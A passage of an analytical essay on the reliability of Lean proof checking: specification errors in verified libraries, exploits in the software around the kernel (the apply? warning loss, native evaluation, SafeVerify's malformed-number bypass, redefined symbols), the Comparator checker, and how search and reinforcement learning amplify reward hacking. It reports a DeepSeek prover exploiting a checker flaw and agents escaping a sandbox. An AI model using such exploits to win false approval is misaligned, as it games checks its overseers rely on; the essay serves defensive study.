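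Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which concerns mathematical functions on byte arrays. Those functions have no memory to overflow. The deployed program did not match the model, and Kang and Kim also require such a match for proofs of safety. A specification requiring the parser never to request more bytes than the file contains would have closed both routes into lean-zip, but it would not have fixed the runtime for its other users.

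Gopinathan thinks the remarkable result is that the agent found no memory errors in the Lean application code. He compares it with a 2011 test of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation passes. But the theorems explain only part of lean-zip's good record. Lean's design prevents most memory errors, and the archive parser had none of its own even though it had no theorems. Fuzzers also mainly detect crashes, and they are poor at detecting when a program decodes a file to the wrong bytes without crashing, which is the kind of mistake the theorem addresses.

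### The dispute over libcrux

With lean-zip, the trouble lay where nobody had written a specification. Libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, became the subject of a quarrel about specifications that somebody did write. (Cryspen has since moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off, as it explains in Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), and its critics' posts now use the name CE Labs.)

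The critics are a security firm, Symbolic Software, and its researcher Nadim Kobeissi. On 5 February 2026 the firm published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) contrasted them with Cryspen's claims that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". A week later Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, that the library was still a pre-release, and that bugs in such projects usually turn up in unverified wrappers and platform code. He added that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

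Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The simplest is a rounding constant. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits and later expands them again. To round a division correctly, one adds half the divisor first, so the expansion of a d-bit number y is

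$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y+2^{\,d-1}}{2^{\,d}} \right\rfloor .$$

In its decompression function, Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. The compression function just above correctly uses 1664, because the divisor there is 3329. For d = 1, the specification expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software overstates the error when it says that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input at all five bit-widths it lists. For 11-bit numbers, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.

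The second error is that the specification of encryption adds a polynomial in a transformed representation to polynomials in the ordinary one, roughly like adding a sound's list of frequencies to its waveform. The third is a lemma that certain 12-bit values, which run from 0 to 4095, all fit in one bit.

According to the firm, the proof checker never checked that lemma. Cryspen's build settings made F*, the proof system it used, accept slow modules without verifying their proofs, and the firm found no script in the repository that turned full checking on. Cryspen's status page still listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan wrote in a post that every change to the code must pass verification before Cryspen merges it. The two accounts contradict each other for those modules, and the firm quotes the build files to support its own.

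The two wrong specifications are weaker evidence for the critics of formal statements than they appear. In both cases, Cryspen's code was correct and only the specification was wrong. The firm argues that completed proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition, but nobody can prove that a correct program matches a specification that requires different output. The errors survived because nobody ran the proofs. An honest attempt would have failed and revealed the mistake, as de Moura predicts.

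HACL* is an older verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan reports that his colleagues twice found bugs in the specifications they were verifying it against, and had to change the code and the proofs. The code and the specification seem to have agreed with each other while both were wrong, which no kernel can detect.

In the June 2026 revision of *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four are in specifications and proofs. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but they were better managed, with clearer documentation and proofs that run automatically. His count fits Bhargavan's point that most bugs occur outside the verified part, but contradicts the claim that the verified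 part had none.

The two sides also dispute each other's conduct. Symbolic Software says in *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) that Cryspen closed the firm's four proposed fixes, blocked its account, reused the fixes without credit and called its disclosures "irresponsible". In his post, Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient while Cryspen investigates. Symbolic Software (2026) acknowledges that Cryspen credited the discoverer when it fixed two later findings in March. Symbolic Software has its own interest in the dispute, since it sells audits and in May released a competitor to one of the libraries it had criticised.

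### How far reading the statement helps

The usual reply is that people can read the statement. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Few people can check the proof, which runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem states only that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If Lean checks the proof, a human has to confirm only that one line of Lean states the theorem correctly. Miranda concedes that this isn't trivial, and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. He still thinks checking the statement is far easier than checking the proof, and he is plainly right about Fermat's theorem.

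The statement of Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to check because it uses only addition and powers of whole numbers. Miranda says that the reader must understand "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions", and most of the difficulty is in the definitions. A theorem that some code implements ML-KEM also fits on one line, but to understand it, a reader must compare pages of definitions with a published standard. The wrong rounding constant stayed in Cryspen's specification for eighteen months, even though a leading expert had written the file.

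The meaning of a theorem about a program also depends on a formal definition of the programming language. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, recommends simpler languages that take a few pages to describe rather than tens of thousands. That would make the statements easier to read, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a guarantee about software in an existing language.

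Experts can misjudge even a short statement. The leading example of a missing condition in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a vector space V. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace that meets the kernel of T only in zero and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The textbook assumes that V has finite dimension, and the Lean version doesn't. The theorem holds without this assumption, although the paper describes it as essential. Given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the kernel has both properties. The missing assumption therefore doesn't make the Lean version exploitable.

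Readers can use the proof assistant to check a formal statement for some errors. Exhibiting one object that satisfies all the hypotheses rules out a contradiction among them. Trying to prove simple facts that ought to follow from a definition can expose a mistake in it. An attempt to prove that zero expands to zero would have exposed the error in Cryspen's constant at four of the five bit-widths, but not for 11-bit numbers, where the faulty formula gets zero right. Tests like these find particular errors, and someone who understands the subject has to devise the tests.

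Formal statements take the most work to read when a system builds a new theory on the way to its result. The final theorem may fit on one line, but that line names an object whose definition depends on perhaps hundreds of others. The reader has to trace these definitions back to concepts that people have already checked, so the work grows with the number of new definitions rather than the length of the theorem. If the prover wrote those definitions while searching for the proof, the reader can't assume that mistakes in them are random, because the search will have kept the ones that made the proof go through.

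## The case that the software around the kernel remains open to exploitation

A harness can report a proof that doesn't exist even when the formal statement means what its author intended and the kernel has no bugs. The verdict also depends on a parser, a set of tactics, the compiled files in which Lean stores its results, a command that lists axioms, and a script that collects the outcome. Critics of this software expect a strong search to find an exploit in it well before finding one in the kernel.

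Evaluators often assume that the whole chain of software is as reliable as the kernel. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes results from ProofBench, a benchmark in which models write Lean proofs of graduate-level problems. Epoch AI says that because the Lean compiler checks the proofs, "scores reflect fully verified formal correctness". That may well be true, but only if the harness reports only what the kernel accepted.

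### Software written for honest users

In a thread on Lean's public forum, Henrik Böving, a developer of Comparator, describes everyday Lean as a fast path that "assumes its user is kind and well intended" and cuts corners for speed (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson, 2026). The assumption suits mathematicians, who gain nothing from a false proof and would be suspicious if a hard theorem suddenly became easy. A training run that rewards every accepted proof has no built-in safeguard of this kind.

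A rough calculation shows why the harness is likely to fail first. Suppose that each attempt has a small probability h of winning false approval through the harness and a probability k of winning it through the kernel. The first false approval then comes through the harness with probability of about

$$\frac{h}{h+k}.$$

Suppose each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of exploiting the harness, the software around the kernel, and a one in 10 million chance of exploiting the kernel itself. The first successful exploit would then have a 99% chance of being in the harness. Nobody has measured either probability, but the harness contains far more code, and most of that code never had to withstand an attack. If the model did exploit the harness first, training would reinforce that behavior, and the model might never produce an attempt that tests the kernel.

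Dougherty and von Hippel make the general argument in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. Their main example is ACL2, an older proof assistant that accepts arbitrary Lisp code. ACL2 lets users mark code as trusted and take responsibility for its soundness. Dougherty and von Hippel used this feature to get ACL2 to accept a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. They anticipate the objection that reviewers read such code with special care, and reply that they assume their coworkers are AIs that tend to reward-hack, so they don't take those coworkers to be competent or trustworthy.

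Lean has a similar weakness. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, May 2025) points out that a submission can change the meaning of a symbol before stating the theorem. In its example, Lean accepts "1 + 0 = 0", and the standard tools print the theorem in exactly that form and show no suspicious axioms. The kernel has correctly checked a true statement about a different operation. The person who posed the problem wrote the right statement, but the submitter changed how Lean reads it.

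### The apply? flaw

In the best-known case, a prover found a flaw without anyone writing an attack. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes two provers that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On PutnamBench, the small model solved 13 problems that the large one had not, which raised their combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. The developers presented this as a skill that reinforcement learning had discovered. They noticed that the small model often used two lemmas about the sizes of finite sets that did not appear in the large model's proofs.

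At least part of this skill consisted of bypassing the checker. The `apply?` tactic searches Lean's library for a lemma that fits the current goal and suggests it to the user. Until the user acts on a suggestion, the goal remains unproved, so Lean fills the gap with a `sorry` and displays a warning. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Lean versions before 4.20.0 could lose that warning when the proof also contained a certain kind of mismatch. Lean then reported success for a theorem that had never passed the kernel's ordinary check.

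Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman count at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek's provers, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Most of the 13 surprising successes remain unexplained, and some may be genuine. Vamshi and Yang cite DeepSeek's own report as saying that the small model exploited the flaw, so the developers evidently corrected their first account.

In this case, ordinary tactics inside a proof were enough to make Lean skip the kernel. This worried Rute because people had believed that only metaprogramming placed before the theorem could do so, and a reviewer can look out for that. These proofs at least looked oddly empty, but he asked what would happen if the next flaw lay in one of Lean's powerful automatic tactics. Short proofs by such tactics are normal, so a reader would have little chance of telling a false success from a real one.

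Lean's release notes describe another way a warning could be lost, and the developers call it an "adversarial soundness attack". A failed internal check no longer stopped the program, and users could redirect the error message. In both cases Lean detected a problem, but the software that reported the result didn't pass the warning on.

### Counting the false successes

Vamshi and Yang found the `apply?` pattern in many of the proofs that DeepSeek's small prover wrote for PutnamBench, and they used an axiom audit to reject those that depended on `sorryAx`. When a proof contained a known suspicious step, they also deleted that step and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

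| Search method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the budget raised the apparent score by five problems but the audited score by only one with independent attempts. It raised the apparent score by 17 and the audited score by nine with tree search. The unaudited figures therefore greatly overstated the value of extra search. Each figure comes from a single run of the benchmark, so the exact ratios could easily change.

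Search alone didn't create the problem, though. Larger budgets seem to have amplified a tendency that DeepSeek's prover already had. Vamshi and Yang applied the same audit to two other provers, on all four benchmarks and at every budget, and found no proof that depended on `sorryAx`. Even DeepSeek's prover produced no such proofs on the two physics benchmarks.

The 2026 paper used Lean 4.15.0 throughout, which still had the flaw, although Lean users had been discussing the DeepSeek case since at least May 2025. Researchers often stay on old versions because a benchmark written for one version of Lean and its library may not compile in the next. A fix therefore reaches the current version of Lean long before it reaches the harnesses used to score provers.

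### The compiler in the trusted base

Lean can prove some statements by calculation, for example by running a test to show that a particular large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation itself in small steps, but compiled code is much faster. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the test, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof.

This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with every place where a library makes the compiler replace a definition with faster code, because Lean doesn't check that the faster code always gives the same answer as the definition. Niels Voss, who took part in Rute's discussion, thought there were hundreds of such replacements in Lean and that they were very unlikely to all be correct.

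In the reference manual, Lean's developers still regard some uses of compiled code as generally trustworthy, such as calls made inside a well-tested tactic. These calls enlarge the trusted base, but that base is fixed and people have examined it. A submitted proof that may call any compiled code is riskier, because its author can look for a case where the compiled answer differs from the kernel's.

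The string-slicing flaw that Trail of Bits found is such a case. For some out-of-range positions, Lean's compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. Lean could therefore prove two contradictory statements about the same text, and the firm's nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on that contradiction. The flaw affects every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report, but they took five days to fix the mismatch between the two results.

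Trail of Bits compared this proof with a 13-million-line formalisation of the same theorem that Anthropic had announced. Anyone can see that the short proof is absurd, but nobody is going to read 13 million lines. To judge the long proof, people have to rely on the tools, which show the same blue ticks for both.

The axiom list reveals the trick, but a harness can still miss it by rejecting only specific axiom names. When Hanson's thread discussed native evaluation in January 2026, the list showed it under two fixed names, one of them `Lean.trustCompiler`. In Trail of Bits' example, it appears as an axiom named after the individual theorem, so a harness that rejected only the old names would have let it through. Permitting only the three standard axioms blocks both forms without the harness needing an update.

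A list of permitted axioms also stops a submission from declaring the result it needs as an axiom and then citing it. Searching the submitted text for the word "axiom" is a weaker defence, since a metaprogram can add declarations that don't appear in the text in their usual form. But some legitimate problems need extra axioms, including several in CombiBench, which Rute mentions. For such a benchmark, somebody has to read each extra axiom before adding it to the permitted list.

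### How a false proof passed SafeVerify

Before Lean had an official tool for checking untrusted proofs, a forum user known as GasStationManager wrote one called SafeVerify. It takes two compiled files, one with the trusted statement and one with the submission. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify rechecks the contents of both files with the kernel, compares the statements, and allows only the standard axioms. PutnamBench has used it to check some submissions to its official leaderboard.

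In January 2026 James Hanson posted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed SafeVerify, and its axiom list contained only one axiom, a standard one. He found it himself, partly by thinking about easier tricks with native evaluation. It isn't a case of AI search, but it shows that several layers of checking can fail together.

The kernel uses fast built-in routines for whole-number arithmetic that rely on each number being stored in memory in the proper form. Hanson's submission used a metaprogram to give the kernel an improperly stored number, and the routines returned contradictory answers about its size. The compiled file preserved the malformed number, so the same error occurred when SafeVerify used the kernel to recheck the file.

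SafeVerify had a check that should have caught this by rejecting definitions marked "unsafe", and Hanson's submission contained one. But SafeVerify looked for them after the replay through the kernel, which had already skipped them. GasStationManager moved the check to the right place and published the fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post.

GasStationManager thought the kernel was partly at fault and should either handle numbers robustly or leave fast arithmetic to the compiler. Böving disagreed, arguing that the kernel can't guard every memory access and that loading compiled files from an untrusted source already gives an attacker half of an exploit. He expected other malformed files to work as well, and called everyday Lean's weaknesses against hostile users systemic and "likely unfixable or very hard to fix". His view explains more of the case, since the fix to SafeVerify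 blocks Hanson's method but SafeVerify still reads compiled files.

Comparator rejected the same proof. It has a separate program write the submission out as text and then reads the text back. The malformed number came out as an ordinary number, and the proof no longer passed the check.

### What Comparator does

In 2025, Rute proposed an official checker that would test exported proofs in a trusted kernel, list their axioms and compare each theorem with a trusted copy. Comparator does all three. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built it for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs.

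The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. The prover supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the next step.

1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox, which limits what the build can change on the machine.
2. A program called lean4export writes the compiled challenge out as text.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
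4. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both exports, together with the basic definitions to which the kernel gives special treatment.
5. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that isn't on the user's list.
6. It sends the whole exported solution through the Lean kernel again and, if the user has enabled it, through nanoda.

Comparator exports the challenge before the solution is built. This order protects the trusted statement, because building a solution can run arbitrary code, and that code can write to the project's build directory, where the compiled challenge is stored.

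Exporting to text also limits how much the user has to trust the exporter. Suppose a hostile solution took control of lean4export during export. If the sandbox held, the attacker could make the exporter write any text, but Comparator would still check that text from the beginning. A text that states the right theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes a correct kernel is a valid proof, however the attacker produced it.

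| Case | What the axiom list shows | What stops it in Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| The `apply?` flaw | `sorryAx`, if the theorem exists at all | The axiom check or the comparison of theorems |
| Native evaluation, including the string flaw | An extra axiom | The axiom check |
| An axiom added by the submission | The added axiom | The axiom check |
| A symbol with a changed meaning | Nothing unusual | The comparison of definitions |
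| Hanson's malformed number | Nothing unusual | The export to text |
| A kernel bug | Nothing unusual | Nothing, unless nanoda rejects the proof |

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives the `apply?` flaw as an example of a problem that Comparator does not address, which is hard to reconcile with Comparator's documented steps. Accounts of the flaw's effect differ. Rute says that Lean never added the theorem to the environment, while Vamshi and Yang, using a later version, found theorems that depended on `sorryAx`. Comparator should reject either result, because a missing theorem should fail its comparison of the two exports and `sorryAx` is not a permitted axiom.

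A changed symbol is much harder to catch without a trusted copy of the statement. The tool LeanParanoia scans for known exploits without such a copy, but its Reservoir page, *LeanParanoia*, states that the tool "cannot guarantee complete soundness". The page recommends checking critical proofs with a tool that compares a solution with a challenge.

### What Comparator takes for granted

Comparator's guarantee depends on six assumptions in its documentation, and some are easy to break by accident.

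The user must control or trust everything the challenge file imports, as well as the project's build settings. For a theorem in standard mathematics, this mostly means trusting Mathlib. People usually download Mathlib already compiled, which the documentation allows if the user trusts that nobody has altered its definitions. When a prover has written new definitions for the theorem, somebody must read them before they go into the challenge file. Otherwise, Comparator will compare the solution with a statement that the prover wrote.

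The user also must not compile the solution, or any other potentially hostile file, before running Comparator, because that build might alter the challenge. This is easy to ensure for a single proof, but a benchmark or training run that checks thousands of submissions needs a clean copy of the project for each one. A script that reuses the same directory violates this requirement from the second submission onwards.

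Another assumption is that the solution doesn't escape the sandbox. Comparator uses a Linux tool called landrun for sandboxing, so the trusted base includes the operating system. Landrun has a known vulnerability that Linux 7.1 will fix, and until then the documented command for running Comparator includes an extra restriction to guard against it. The user must also run Comparator from an account without administrator privileges, because those would make an escape more damaging. OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox in July by using a permitted service in a way the testers hadn't foreseen, so this assumption deserves at least as much attention as the kernel. A user can avoid relying on landrun by obtaining the solution already built, provided that the build didn't compromise the machine that does the checking.

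The sandbox also lets a build read the entire file system, although Böving says it has no network access. Reading files doesn't make a false theorem pass, but it could spoil a benchmark. If the machine stored reference solutions, a submission could find and copy one, giving a valid proof without showing any ability to prove theorems.

Comparator requires the landrun and lean4export programs, and its documentation asks users to compile landrun from the latest source. The checker's distribution is therefore part of the trusted base, because a user who downloads a compromised or outdated copy gets none of the guarantee. Reservoir's *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark of theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, tells users to check all proofs with Comparator and landrun. But its setup instructions download a prebuilt copy of landrun, and their command omits the extra restriction. They also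 use Comparator's version for Lean 4.28.0, which predates the two kernel fixes of July 2026. The instructions may be older than the advice they depart from. Even so, the benchmark uses the strictest available tool but doesn't quite meet the conditions for that tool's guarantee.

The remaining documented assumption is that the Lean kernel is correct. With nanoda enabled, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but the sample settings in the Comparator and FormalQualBench documentation leave nanoda off.

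The assumption that Comparator's own code works appears in Lean's manual but not in Comparator's list. Comparator is a compiled Lean program that reads text from an untrusted source. Because it bans native evaluation, the proofs it accepts don't depend on the compiler, but Comparator itself still does. The string flaw and the memory flaw that Gopinathan's agent found while testing lean-zip were both in code that compiled Lean programs can use. Nobody has shown that either flaw affects Comparator, but they show that the software under a checker can have serious faults that go unnoticed for a long time.

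Some challenges also leave a definition blank for the prover to fill in. For example, a challenge meant to settle whether a conjecture is true might require a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to the blank, which the prover is meant to fill with "true" or "false". A prover can instead enter the conjecture itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. Comparator accepts this, and according to its documentation, such solutions always need an additional check, possibly by a person.

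### Whether these are ordinary engineering faults

A commenter on Dougherty and von Hippel's essay accepts most of their examples but rejects the pessimistic conclusion. The commenter thinks proof assistants are much closer to withstanding attack than other systems, and blames Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort rather than "any fundamental difficulty". The commenter also said the kernel had no known holes, but that was before July 2026, when a kernel bug let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, described on skybrian's link blog. The record mostly supports the separate claim about the surrounding software.

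Every harness flaw described above has an identifiable cause and an existing remedy. In the table, only the kernel bug gets past Comparator with its standard settings. Comparator's export to text and list of permitted axioms also stop tricks that nobody has thought of yet, which is much better than patching each trick as it appears. With a shared official checker, one fix helps everyone who uses it, whereas laboratories that write their own harnesses can each make their own mistakes. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation already accepts solutions automatically if they pass Comparator, and by September 2026 Lean listed 264 problems solved by the leading entrant, Axiom Prover.

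The reply is weak because a known remedy protects only people who use it. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious, but it also says that Comparator should be necessary only in high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. A researcher who reads only the second statement could reasonably skip Comparator when training a prover, even though training puts more pressure on a checker than almost any competition.

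Speed is another obstacle. Chris Bailey, the author of nanoda, argued in Rute's discussion that rechecking a complete environment suits a high-profile result but is too slow for an AI training loop. He also expected AI developers to put their own requirements ahead of a standard tool whenever the two conflicted. GasStationManager replied that a checker used in training determines what the model learns, so an exploitable one produces a worse prover.

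Strict checking need not take a prohibitive amount of compute if the harness runs a quick check on every attempt and the strict check only on those that pass. Very few attempts pass on hard problems. More will pass as provers improve, so the saving will shrink, but the harness must still run the strict check before it assigns the reward. Vamshi and Yang ran their audit after the search had finished, so it corrected the published scores but not the rewards that had guided the tree search towards false proofs.

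## How search pressure affects learned reward models and exact checkers

AI developers often score a model's answers with a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts human or expert judgement. If they optimise hard against that score, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off and then falls. Defenders of the kernel argue that a proof checker avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules and estimates nothing, which is true if the checker has no flaws. A checker with a rare flaw also fails under enough search pressure, but abruptly, and at first on only a few statements.

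### How a learned reward fails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality falls under this kind of pressure. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to measure true quality.

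They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's answers, using the distance

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})} .$$

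The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, with natural logarithms. True reward R followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. R is zero for the original model and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

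If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, d is about 3.16 and true reward falls to 1.16. Under the formula, it returns to zero at d = 5, after roughly 200 billion samples. True reward therefore declines slowly as samples increase, but every answer the system selects after the peak is worse on average than one it could have selected with fewer samples.

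The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, about 55 with the same constants. Reinforcement learning moves a much greater distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the later peak doesn't make it safer. Gao and colleagues warn against using $d$ to compare the two methods.

The decline seems to come from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy learns to reward length, and the search goes on to produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, true quality would keep rising, by half as much as the score.

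Later work has mostly confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Theory also predicts that best-of-n over-optimises at large n whenever the reward model has a fixed error, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) recounts.

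The main revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and took the best of up to 8,192 answers. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the search may use. Once K passes log M, more search brings no further gain, and only more data can raise the limit. Data raises it very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling what a thousand comparisons achieve would take a trillion. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, since plain log M fitted one set of results almost as well.

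Gao and colleagues also compared language models of two sizes, and true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is mildly reassuring about stronger search, but they tested only two sizes and thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They expected the curves might break down for models that could.

### How a rare flaw in an exact checker fails

For an exact checker, the formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, replaces these curves, where ε is the chance that one attempt wins approval through a flaw. The table sets ε at one in a billion, then assumes that hardening cuts it a hundredfold. The learned-reward column uses the best-of-n example above, and its values beyond 60,000 samples are extrapolated from the best-of-n formula.

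| Attempts | True reward under a learned proxy | Chance of a false approval, ε = 10⁻⁹ | After hardening, ε = 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.00014% | 0.0000014% |
| 1 million | 1.02 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 billion | 0.29 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

At a million attempts, the learned reward is well past its peak, while the flawed checker has almost certainly made no mistake. This is a large practical advantage, but it also makes a clean record weak evidence about stronger search. If n independent attempts produce no false approval, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 3/n. A million clean attempts therefore rule out only flaws more common than about three in a million, so we learn almost nothing from them about what a billion attempts will find.

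A billion attempts is a realistic number. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems, and a thousand attempts on each of a million problems would make a billion. If hardening divides ε by 100, the search needs 100 times as many attempts to face the same risk. That is useful, but the risk still depends on the number of attempts, n, unless ε = 0, and only then does the checker differ in kind from a learned reward.

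Over-optimising against a learned reward model lowers the average quality of everything the system selects, while a false approval by an exact checker leaves the other proofs unaffected. Ten billion attempts at ε = 10⁻⁹ produce about ten false approvals, perhaps among hundreds of millions of valid proofs. That error rate is negligible for someone who wants a good average, but someone who wants to know whether one particular theorem is true needs to know whether it is among the ten.

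### Why the chance of a hit doesn't stay constant

The table assumes that ε stays the same from one attempt to the next, but training changes it. If a statement is false, the only accepted submissions are those that exploit a flaw. Suppose each training update doubles the odds of whatever earned a reward. An exploit that starts at one in a billion attempts then reaches about one in a thousand after 20 updates, still too rare to notice on a chart of the pass rate, and about half of all attempts after 30. Real training uses finite batches, so the model learns nothing about the exploit until it first samples it, and the change can then be more abrupt.

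On a provable statement, the same doubling applies to valid proofs and exploits, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, treat this as the baseline. If training reaches the exact optimum of its usual objective, which includes a penalty for departing from the original model, the share of accepted answers that are false stays the same as before training. Some researchers therefore hold that models inherit their exploits, while others report that training amplifies them.

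Li and colleagues tested when each happens in a setting small enough to compute exactly. They trained a tiny language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When each problem had its own, training cut the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 shared one, that share ended at 16% on average, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half ended below the starting level. With triple the learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

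An error can spread across problems because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Each problem where a wrong answer is accepted makes the model more likely to give that answer everywhere, and each problem where it is rejected makes the model less likely to do so. Under simplifying assumptions, an error spreads if the share of problems where it is accepted exceeds the model's overall pass rate.

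Li and colleagues didn't study proof checkers, but their finding suggests a risk for them. A trick that exploits one badly translated statement works only on that statement, so training on thousands of others should tend to suppress it. A proof of `False` can be used to prove any statement, which makes it the extreme case of a shared error. A model that learned this exploit on false statements could then also use it on provable ones, where it would otherwise have found valid proofs. How strong this effect would be in a large prover is unknown.

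*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a related feedback loop. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so as that share grows, so does the pressure towards more of them. Other effects can oppose this pressure and sometimes reverse it.

An agent that reads source code breaks the model in another way, because it doesn't sample at random. Suppose that a flaw turns up in one in a billion ordinary proof attempts, but that an agent has a 1% chance of noticing it each time it reads the kernel. If the readings are independent, 300 of them find the flaw with probability

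$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

For a kernel the size of nanoda, that means reading at most 1.5 million lines, which is trivial compared with making a billion proof attempts. Once the agent knows the flaw, ε for its next attempt is close to one. Trail of Bits found the string-slicing flaw by using an AI system to review code, and Patrick Hulin found one of July's kernel bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes.

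Hardening can protect a checker much more against random attempts than against agents that read its code. A new check that blocks the inputs a prover is likely to produce by accident may cut ε a hundredfold for random attempts, but leave a neighbouring case just as easy to find by reading the code. Developers can use the same agents to find that case first, so code reading speeds up both attack and repair.

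### Gradual errors and exact flaws

A learned reward gives partial credit. If it scores slightly longer answers slightly higher, the search can exploit that mistake in small steps. A kernel rejects a submission that almost exploits a flaw just as it rejects any other bad proof, so the search gets no score for being close, although an agent may learn something from the error message. This is probably the best reason to expect a kernel to last much longer than a reward model under the same number of blind attempts.

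Whether a checker is a program or a neural network doesn't determine whether it is safe. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why access-control software had allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation names the features that determined the decision and no others, and a program can compute these exactly. When the researchers used this exact measure as the reward, the model's score on unseen policies rose from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

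They also tried a reward that checked only whether the named features were sufficient to fix the decision. The model learned to name nearly everything, since adding features never makes a list less sufficient. It scored 0.940 on this reward while its true score fell to 0.667. The true score fell in all ten repetitions of the experiment, though the size of the drop varied a lot. This reward was a deterministic calculation with no learned part, but replacing one stage of the exact measure with a language model as judge did no harm.

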